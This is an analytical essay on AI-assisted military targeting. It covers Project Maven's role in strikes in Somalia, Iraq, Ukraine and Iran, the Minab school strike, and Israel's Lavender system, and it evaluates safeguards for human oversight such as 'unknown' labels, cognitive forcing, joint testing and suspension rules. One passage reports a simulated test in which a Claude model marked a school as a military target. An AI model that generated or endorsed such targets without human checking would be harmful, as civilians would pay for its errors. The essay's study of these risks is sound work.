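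The destruction of the school in Minab surfaced quickly because a school has a known address and parents know which children went there that morning. The Associated Press (2026) quotes a US official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. When a strike hits a single lorry on a farm track at night, there is no similar record of who was there, and the driver's family may not know which army fired or whom to tell.

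The cause of the Minab strike has been much slower to emerge. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer. They reportedly submitted their findings in April 2026, but more than four months after the strike, about two dozen senators complained that Congress had not received them, CNN reported. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said he believed a human had decided with help from AI, as EconoTimes reported that day in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is probably right, but it leaves open whether the AI's help was sound.

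Officials may have been warned before the strike that the school's entry was out of date. Officers are supposed to check older target data against recent imagery, and three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts reminding them to do this. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays their account, officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". It is unclear how these alerts relate to the function that Palantir later added to Maven. If the sources are right, more warnings of the same kind would not have helped unless somebody had the time and authority to stop and check the target.

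## Has machine detection made strikes safer or more dangerous for civilians?

Public evidence doesn't show whether machine detection has made the average strike safer for civilians, largely because armed forces seldom disclose which strikes it influenced. The evidence is stronger that it helps armed forces find and strike more targets, which can raise the number of civilians killed even if each strike becomes safer.

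The civilian death toll is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed per strike. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a year and kills 40 civilians. If a classifier halves the average from 0.4 deaths per strike to 0.2, but also finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 300 strikes, the toll rises to 60. Supporters of machine detection mostly argue about the average and critics mostly about the number of strikes, so both can be right.

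### Would software have stopped the Kabul strike?

Supporters say that software doesn't tire and can notice people whom a crew under pressure would miss, like the shepherd in the old drone video. Some Maven staff go further. Kraus quotes one who wrote on LinkedIn that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. Google left Maven after its employees protested in 2018, and Maven had no part in the Kabul strike. Another staff member, who had seen US forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

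The Kabul claim is plausible for the last two minutes before the launch, when a child was visible but easy to miss. A box around the child might have led somebody to call off the strike, if the model had recognised such a small figure and the crew had noticed the box in time. The claim is much weaker for the eight hours before that, because the people watching could already see the driver and had misread what he was doing, an error that a box labelled "person" would not have corrected.

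A Google engineer who opposed the Maven contract complained to Manson that people say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". The Kabul example shows one way, but a model that can find a child in a courtyard won't protect that child if its user has set it to find missile launchers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that armed forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

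### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's first deployment allows a rare comparison of strikes before and after machine detection. The programme began in April 2017, and the deputy defense secretary wanted AI in the field by the end of that year. According to Shabibi, citing Manson, Maven reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia that December, the same month it reached the wars in Iraq and Syria.

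Shabibi's analysis for The Intercept and Airwars compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using Airwars' records of alleged US strikes and the lowest number of civilian deaths reported for each. The analysis was published in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of this table follows from the first two.

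| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike (minimum) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. To keep the total at 25, the toll per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent.

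The higher toll per strike could be due to chance. The shares in the table imply that about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and about 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. If the risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would still appear roughly one time in four. Deaths vary even more than incidents, because a single strike can kill dozens of people. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes two attacks in Yemen in 2025 that together killed more civilians than the minimum count for all 217 strikes in Somalia. The rise in the number of strikes, though, is far too large to be due to chance.

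The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars grades the reports it collects, and a report from two or more credible sources can count as "fair". Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 deaths since 2007 from incidents graded fair or confirmed by the US. The new analysis gives 104 for only four years, so it probably includes weaker reports, unless Airwars has revised its records. The US had confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia by the time of that page, which is very likely too few. The Nation's *Death From Above* (2019) reports that Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. Investigations like Amnesty's may also have made deaths in the later period more likely to be recorded.

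### What else changed in Somalia in 2017

The rules for US strikes in Somalia changed before the software arrived. In the spring of 2017, the Trump administration designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces could attack only people who threatened the United States, and they needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians. Afterwards, The Nation reports, they could attack anyone they judged to be a member of the insurgent group al-Shabaab, with less vetting by other agencies. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that approval moved from the White House to lower levels of command. The military also made more use of private contractors.

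These changes could have produced the whole pattern in the table without any software. Commanders who may attack more people and need fewer approvals will carry out more strikes, and commanders who need less certainty that civilians are absent will probably kill more civilians per strike. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports a separate investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, which reviewed 884 air operations and linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm is acceptable. More recent strikes in Somalia also suggest that policy matters a great deal. Oladipo counts 144 in the first year of Trump's second term, more than half the total for his entire first term. Maven had been in service for years by then, so its introduction can't explain that jump.

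Maven's early performance is another reason to doubt that it caused much of the increase. The special operators who disconnected it found uses for it only later, though it might still have contributed to strikes in 2018 and 2019. The analysis could better separate the two causes by splitting the earlier period at the spring of 2017, because the next eight months were after the new rules but before Maven. If the strike rate had already jumped in those months, the rules would be the more likely cause.

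Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. The analysis is more useful as evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer. The toll per strike didn't fall, though it might have if Maven had made strikes much safer. But the figures don't rule out a benefit, because the looser rules could have offset it.

### Ukraine, Iraq and Syria

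Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, and in 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting. The system's first large-scale use for targeting came in Ukraine in 2022. On some days, the corps passed Ukrainian forces 70 points of interest, each typically with a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. The record was 267 in a day, or about one every five and a half minutes.

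Ukraine is good evidence that Maven can help people find targets quickly, but we can learn little from it about the danger to civilians. The corps was looking for a regular army's equipment near a front line, where a classifier is more often right. Nobody has published how many of the points were wrong, or what Ukrainian forces hit when they fired at them.

The strikes of 2 February 2024 in Iraq and Syria, one of which killed the student al-Rawi, are better evidence, because a US official linked them to Maven. Shabibi and Croft write that the strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians across more than 85 targets. Even three deaths would be far fewer per target than in Somalia. But the targets included command centres and rocket launchers, whose locations are probably easier to establish than a man's membership of al-Shabaab. The strikes also reportedly killed up to five medical workers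 from an Iraqi militia. If so, the comparison would change, because the laws of war protect medical staff.

Whitworth, the former NGA director, presented Maven's speed as a success. According to Shabibi and Croft, he said that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that Maven could support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The officer who told Manson about pressing "Accept. Accept. Accept." may have been working at about that pace. A minute is very little time to find out who lives in a house, though it is plenty of time to dismiss a box around a rock.

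### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran has been the largest test of Maven so far. O'Connor reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, beginning on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. In her interview with Hendrix, Manson cautions that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI". Large air forces can strike many targets from lists drawn up by hand. But she reports that US Central Command credits AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds.

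The Maven Smart System included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, but reports differ on what Claude contributed. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. People have different things to check when a model proposes targets than when it sorts existing intelligence.

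An article in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision, and argues that existing review processes were not built for that pace. But 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes, and many people can review targets at once. If 100 officers had shared the work, each target could have had nearly two and a half hours of one officer's time. Planners had also been developing targets in Iran for years and could have checked them long before the war.

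The better question is whether the military's capacity to check targets grew along with its target list. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, says that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Meanwhile, Central Command's civilian-protection team had shrunk to one person. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Neither office reviewed every target, so their shortages don't prove that any particular check was missing. But the critics' strongest evidence is that the military was cutting the staff who look for mistakes just as it prepared to strike more targets.

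The war with Iran so far doesn't support the possible counterargument that striking quickly can save civilians overall by shortening a war. O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region nearly nine months after the first strikes. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

### What investigators have found about the Minab school

The main known cause of the strike on the school in Minab is outdated information about the site. Sources told CNN that the military believed it was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. But a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the site's layout had changed by early 2016, with separate entrances, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

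The outdated entry may have survived because few people were looking at it. The New York Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with the old information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite images with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

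AI's role is less certain. Semafor's sources blamed people, but a later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reports that Pentagon investigators found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and "an over-reliance on artificial intelligence". The Pentagon had not released the findings by late November 2026, so outsiders cannot see what evidence supports the finding about AI or how much weight the investigators gave it.

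"Over-reliance" could mean several things. A model might have misclassified the school as a military site, but no public account describes this. Maven might have ranked the site highly because the database listed it as military, which would be an ordinary result of bad data. Or staff might have skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. This fits the Los Angeles Times' report that some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and it would reconcile the two accounts, because relying too much on software is a human error. AI reportedly contributed to the strike, but present evidence does not show that it misclassified the school as a base.

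In a test published in November, Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 per cent of simulated trials run by the evaluation company Vals, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). This is a reason not to let such a model choose targets unsupervised. But a simulation months later can't show what Maven did, or what its users saw, on the day of the strike.

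Supporters of machine detection can also cite Minab. Software that compares satellite pictures over time could have detected the new entrances and the play area, and could have checked every site on the list for similar changes. It might have saved the children if the military had used it to recheck old targets as well as to process new ones. Somebody would still have had to act on the warning, which is uncertain given the reports that officials ignored existing alerts.

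### Gospel and Lavender

Before the war with Iran, Israel's use of AI in Gaza had raised the same worry about volume. Its military used a platform called the Gospel to generate potential targets and a tool called Lavender to identify people with apparent links to Hamas. According to Shabibi and Croft, Lavender had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. Lavender looks for patterns in data about people, so it is more like SKYNET than the road classifier.

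An Israeli intelligence source said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks, compared with roughly nine years at half an hour each. An army that wanted careful checks would therefore have needed many more officers or a much shorter list.

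The Israeli military disputes this account. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and has said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both accounts could be accurate, since a rule can require independent verification while a busy unit spends 20 seconds on it. Records of how long officers spent on each target, and what evidence they opened, could resolve the dispute, but the military has not published any.

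### The restraint argument

Even a tool that never misidentifies a target could make a war more destructive. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the laws of war never require an army to attack everything it may lawfully attack. Armies have usually attacked less than the law allows, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they couldn't find enough targets, a limit that decision-support systems largely remove.

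Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. That is 18,250 a year, or about 180 times as many. To illustrate with invented death rates, suppose the army strikes every target, and the AI-assisted strikes kill an average of 0.05 civilians each instead of 0.5. The total still rises from 50 deaths a year to about 910. Each strike might be lawful, because the rule of proportionality compares the expected civilian harm of each attack with its expected military advantage and sets no limit on the total harm.

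The argument also applies to strikes that are lawful but unwise. The War on the Rocks article notes that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might wreck ceasefire talks or anger an ally. No fixed rule determines whether forces should strike, so the question is easy to neglect when the next target is already on the screen.

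Shereshevsky and Shany discuss tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that use these systems, for example by presuming a strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or by allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that a stricter rule might encourage the other side to place more of its forces among civilians.

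The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says. Its main weakness is assuming that an army with fewer identified targets would do less damage. An army that can't find the enemy's guns might hold its fire, but it might also shell the whole district they are in. Shereshevsky leaves open whether states fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without these systems.

Iran may provide some evidence. ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), an Iranian news agency's summary of O'Connor's article, relays an Axios report that Admiral Cooper told the Pentagon in July 2026 that US forces had largely exhausted their list of targets in Iran. If the restraint argument is right, planners in that position will tend to add less important sites to the list, because the software makes them easy to find. Comparing the targets struck before and after July could show whether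 they did.

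## Which safeguards help commanders catch a faulty classifier?

The two kinds of safeguard with the best support are making analysts think before they see a label and testing analysts and classifier together on cases the classifier gets wrong. Most of the evidence comes from nursing, meal planning and photo labelling, so it is a better guide to which safeguards to try than to how well they would work in war.

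Requiring a person to approve each target is a weak safeguard by itself. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that human control can make things worse. US Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

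### An "unknown" label

The road classifier has only two labels, military and civilian, so even a combine harvester must be assigned one of them. Adding an "unknown" label would let the map show when a vehicle's classification is uncertain.

*Conformal prediction* is one method for deciding when to label a vehicle "unknown". In a simple version, the staff run the classifier on vehicles whose true type they know and record the score it gives the correct label. They set a cut-off that 95 per cent of those scores reach, say 0.20. For each new vehicle, the software keeps every label that scores at least 0.20. For the canvas-covered truck, which scores 0.83 for military and 0.17 for civilian, it keeps only "military". For a truck that scores 0.75 for military and 0.25 for civilian, it would keep both labels, and the map would show the truck as unknown.

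If new vehicles resemble the ones in the test, the labels kept will include the right one about 95 per cent of the time. But this is an average over all vehicles, and only 2 per cent of those on the invented road are military, so the classifier could meet the target while labelling every army vehicle civilian. To prevent this, the staff need a separate cut-off for each type, which requires many known army vehicles.

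Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested this kind of display on 600 people. Each person labelled 16 photographs, 12 of them degraded with heavy artificial snow, frost or blur. People had either no help, the model's best guess, its ten best guesses or a conformal set. Those who saw the sets were less accurate than those who saw the ranked guesses on clean photographs, but more accurate on degraded ones. An "unknown" label may therefore be useful in unfamiliar conditions, even if it is a nuisance in ordinary ones.

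Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found in a randomised trial that people did better with sets of possible labels that grow when the model is unsure than with sets of a fixed size. But even the ideal way to use such a set is not fully defined, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), so a headquarters would have to write its own rule. If it leaves unknown vehicles off the map, they become misses, but if half the vehicles on the map are marked unknown, the staff will probably stop looking at them.

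The method also fails when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives a harvester a score of 0.90 for "military", the method keeps only that label. It probably would have kept a single label for many of the wrong answers in the Air Force's 2021 test too.

### Showing doubt on the map

A reliable confidence range comes from checking vehicles on the road, not from the model's score. Suppose staff have checked 30 vehicles on this road that scored about 0.83 and found that 3 were military. The symbol could then show "3 of 30", or a roughly 2 to 27 per cent chance that the vehicle is military.

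The classifier's probabilities have to be visible without any effort by the user. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) describes an experiment with a simulated battle on a military map application. Users understood the situation better when each target's probabilities appeared in a label than when they had to hover over a dot to see them. The experiment compared only these two designs, with a small number of users.

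Showing commanders the source image beside the label may not be enough, because a study of nurses suggests that people can have the evidence in front of them and still follow the machine. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes how 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and in some cases it also showed an algorithm's prediction of an emergency.

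Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 per cent better than without help when the predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that they worried more about the safe patients than about the emergencies. Nurses easily handled some of the cases with misleading predictions when they worked without help. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which is uncomfortably similar to a red symbol on a map. The image should probably be larger than the label, or appear before it.

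A mark can also show which symbols rest on a machine's classification alone. NGA's "machine-generated" border is a precedent. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that it includes a matrix showing whether a machine analysed the image, sent out the product, or both. Whitworth hoped this would lead commanders to ask more questions, though nobody has published evidence that it does. On the bridge road, the mark would let a briefer say "eleven military vehicles, nine of them unchecked". The mark would lose its value if nearly every symbol carried it, or if one hurried click removed it. Instead of just removing the mark after a click, the software could record what the person looked at before confirming the label.

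### Judging the vehicle before seeing the label

Designers can make people think before they accept a machine's answer by asking for their own answer first, delaying the machine's answer, or showing it only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such measures, called *cognitive forcing*, on 199 people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

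| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing measures, such as having people answer before seeing the AI's answer, more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, without measurably worsening overall performance. But people with no AI did much better on those questions, so forcing offset only part of the harm from the AI's errors. The experiment found no significant difference between the individual measures, so it doesn't show that answering first is the best one.

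People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that users gave the lowest ratings to the forcing designs that worked best. An army that chose its display based on operators' preferences could easily choose a less effective one.

If analysts monitoring a road review only the 134 vehicles that the classifier flags as military each day, they know every vehicle's label even when the software hides it. The software also has to show them vehicles labelled civilian, for example 134 chosen at random. At two minutes a vehicle, the 268 checks take about nine hours of analysts' time a day.

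Analysts can also use the mixed queue to look for army vehicles that the classifier missed. If they can recognise these vehicles, a week of checks has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one.

### A second source or a better look

A second source with independent errors was the most powerful check in the earlier arithmetic, raising the predictive value from 27 to 87 per cent. To judge whether two reports are independent, staff need to know where each came from, including the camera, the model and the model's version.

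Requiring a second source can cause the staff to miss enemy vehicles. If a truck counts as military only after a radio intercept confirms it, the trucks in an enemy column that keeps radio silence will never count as military. The staff could keep such vehicles on the map as unconfirmed and require the second source only before a strike.

When the threat allows, a commander can also wait for a better look. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but in Kabul eight hours of the same video only strengthened the mistake about Zemari Ahmadi's car. Waiting is more useful if the staff first write down what would change their minds, such as a side view that shows hay under the canvas, and then send a drone to look for it. The delay adds little risk if the truck is an hour from the nearest friendly troops, but may be too dangerous if it is a missile launcher about to fire.

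### Testing the analyst and the classifier together

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already covers much of the testing a classifier needs. It calls for a set of test data that shares nothing with the training data and that developers never see. The set has to represent the conditions of use and include unfamiliar examples. For the road classifier, that would mean images of local farm lorries, in local weather, taken from the height at which the drone flies.

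The manual also tells testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testing the software alone can't show this, and the think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a model may not match its performance in operations.

Testers also need to report results separately for cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong. Someone who saw only the overall results of the meal experiment would have approved the AI with explanations, without learning how badly people did when the AI was wrong.

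A joint test for the bridge road would show analysts the same clips with and without the classifier. Some clips would have correct labels, some would have farm lorries labelled "military", and some would have army trucks with no box. The testers would have to include these errors deliberately, since a random sample might contain very few. They would also need long runs of correct labels between errors, because analysts who see a mistake every few minutes stay unusually alert.

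The nurse researchers concede in AI Frontiers that this makes joint tests slow and expensive. They also warn that fixing each failure found in a test doesn't make a system safe, because every test misses some failures and a fix can introduce new ones.

The Pentagon may not carry out all the tests its manual describes. The manual excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that summarises the classifier's detections. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that a board created under the department's January 2026 strategy can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The strategy also calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to test them with their users. According to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, government auditors found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible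 AI were incomplete in April 2026.

### Checks in use and a rule for switching off

Once the classifier is in use, the mixed queue can show whether it has become worse. If the enemy halved the detection rate by repainting its trucks, the map would barely change, but the analysts would find about 11 army vehicles a week among the sampled "civilian" ones, up from about 2. This again assumes that the new paint doesn't fool the analysts too. The queue contains only vehicles that the model detected, so somebody also has to watch random stretches of raw video for trucks it missed.

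The staff also need to record results by place, season and model version, but this leaves little evidence for each combination. For example, three hundred checks spread evenly over ten districts and four seasons leave seven or eight per combination, too few to reveal anything but a collapse in performance. Commanders may therefore have to concentrate their checks on the places where they are about to act.

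The manual requires testers to support timely detection of changes in the data and ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. A headquarters would also need a threshold for taking those steps. For example, it could check 30 randomly chosen flagged vehicles each day, which takes an hour, and suspend the "military" label if 3 or fewer are military. On a normal day about 8 would be military, and chance alone would trigger the rule on about 2 days in 100. If civilians fled and the share of flagged vehicles that were military fell to 11 per cent, the rule would have a 58 per cent chance of being triggered on the first day.

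Smaller faults would take longer to find. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 8 per cent, the rule would catch the change on only about one day in six, so the staff should also add up each week's results. A low count can mean instead that fewer army vehicles used the road. Suspending the label is still sensible then, because most of the flags are wrong either way.

If the classifier is faulty, the software could switch to a safer mode that still draws boxes around vehicles but no longer labels them "military". A commander in the middle of a battle may still refuse to turn the label off if nobody is left to sort the vehicles by hand. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use such a tool, and that each unit have a responsible AI officer who records and reports the tool's failures. That officer could also have the authority to suspend the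 label, as long as nobody judges the officer by how many targets the unit finds.

### Training on the tool's failures

Operators should experience the classifier's mistakes before they depend on it. In the Modern War Institute article, the Army psychologist Michael Hay proposes that units at the Army's combat training centres practise with AI that is wrong, degraded or unavailable, as soldiers practise with a map and compass in case satellite navigation fails. He also wants experiments on how lack of sleep changes soldiers' use of AI, and on whether scores, ranked lists or colour codes mislead them most. CSET says operators involved in lethal operations should have to pass an examination.

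There is more evidence that training is needed than that it works. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), an account of the nurse study, says that brief training is not enough. The researchers also found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from its mistakes. Analysts who have practised spotting one mislabelled make of farm lorry may catch that mistake but miss a different one, and a long run of correct labels can make them less cautious. Instructors could keep analysts alert by inserting known errors during ordinary shifts, as long as the false symbols never reached the real map.

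Training every user thoroughly would take a lot of time. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and one day of training for each would take over 400 working years in total. An army could start with the much smaller group who confirm labels or approve strikes, but platoon leaders also act on the symbols they see.

### Explanations, ignored warnings and lost time

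Explanations, which suppliers often offer as a safeguard, can persuade people without helping them find errors. In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations did worst when the AI was wrong. In the nurse study, notes highlighting the relevant data had very little influence once the red bar was on the screen, even when the data contradicted the bar.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found no clear effect of explanations on reliance either. Its 48 participants agreed with an AI's parole decisions 59 per cent of the time without explanations and 57 per cent with them. This measure includes agreement with both right and wrong decisions, so it can't show whether explanations helped people reject the wrong ones.

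A useful explanation would give the analyst something to check, such as "no side view, and never tested on this make of lorry", which points out missing evidence. "Looks like an army truck" only repeats the label. The Ohio State researchers similarly want displays to show where a machine's assessment may not match the world, even when the machine has detected no problem.

People can also ignore warnings, as officials reportedly did with alerts about old target data before the strike on the school in Minab. A firmer safeguard is for the software to block any symbol based only on a machine's classification from a target list until somebody names a second source. A hurried officer could still enter a worthless source, but reviewers would later have a record of what the officer relied on.

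The most serious objection to checking is that it uses up the time the tool was bought to save. C4ISRNET reports that troops using Maven can now pass a target along in under a minute. If each check took two minutes, checking the 1,000 decisions an hour that Whitworth described would occupy 33 analysts full time, more than the team of 20 he praised.

On the invented road, though, the classifier still saves about 87 per cent of the work, because people need to look at fewer vehicles. Checking all 2,000 vehicles by hand at two minutes each would take 67 hours, compared with nine hours for the mixed queue.

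A headquarters can also require more confirmation for more consequential decisions. Sending a drone for another look needs no confirmation, while a strike might need two independent sources. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that governments should redesign oversight for machine speed and agree in advance which judgements must remain human. It also argues that armed forces should use the same technology to improve oversight. For instance, software could compare new satellite images with every old entry on a target list.

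### The bridge road with every safeguard in place

Suppose the headquarters has adopted all these measures when the canvas-covered truck comes into view. The classifier still gives the truck a score of 0.83. The map shows an outlined symbol marked "machine only", with "3 of 30" beside it. An analyst sees the truck in the mixed queue without its label, can't tell what it is, and rewinds the video to the farmyard. The commander has no troops near the bridge and sends the drone to view the truck from the side, where the camera shows hay. The staff remove the symbol and add the truck to the record of false alarms for that make of truck.

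If the truck had belonged to the army and the classifier had labelled it civilian, it would probably have crossed the bridge unnoticed, because only about 7 per cent of the vehicles labelled civilian enter the queue each day. The safeguards could reveal within a week or two that the classifier was missing trucks of this kind, but the guns this truck supplied might open fire that night. A truck that the classifier had drawn no box around would be even harder to catch, because an analyst would have to be watching the right stretch of raw video.

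Some faults would mislead the analysts as well as the model. If the enemy's disguise is good enough, every check that uses the drone's camera will wrongly identify the truck as civilian. A second source can be wrong too, as the database entry for the school in Minab was. If a database still listed the farmyard as an army depot, the staff might take that as confirmation that the truck was military.

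The side view also can't show who is driving. A vehicle would still pass every check of its type if a farmer were driving an army truck that the enemy had abandoned, or if soldiers were driving a farm lorry they had borrowed that morning.

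## Do rules on autonomous weapons cover a tool that only informs?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons does not cover a classifier that only puts labels on a map, but the law of war applies to anyone who uses those labels to plan an attack. A commander who mistakenly strikes a farmer's lorry has the same legal duties whether the error came from a classifier, an outdated database or a tired analyst.

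### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updates a 2012 policy, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions and give operators controls they can understand. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

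The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The road classifier can't attack anything, so it is neither kind of weapon.

Whether the directive covers a classifier depends more on what carries it than on the harm a wrong label could do. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that a remotely operated armed drone counts as a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive would cover a classifier that ran on such a drone and pointed out targets to its operator, as part of the weapon, but not one that ran on an unarmed drone and sent the same label to a headquarters, which then called in an aircraft. Covering the classifier might also change less than it seems, because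 semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior officials' approval.

"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning either. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. In its appeal to Congress, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. Outsiders also can't tell how strictly officials apply it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through review.

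### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI quickly and to ensure that all the AI they adopt, which would include the road classifier, is reliable, robust and controllable.

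A revised directive could explicitly cover decision-support systems. In *Final Gallego Letter Directive 3000.09* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by these systems' targeting recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-run "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

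The Pentagon has revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter, approved in April 2026, under which AI is expected to initiate actions while people monitor it. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The official's statement could be true of the bridge road even if every commander there believed every red symbol.

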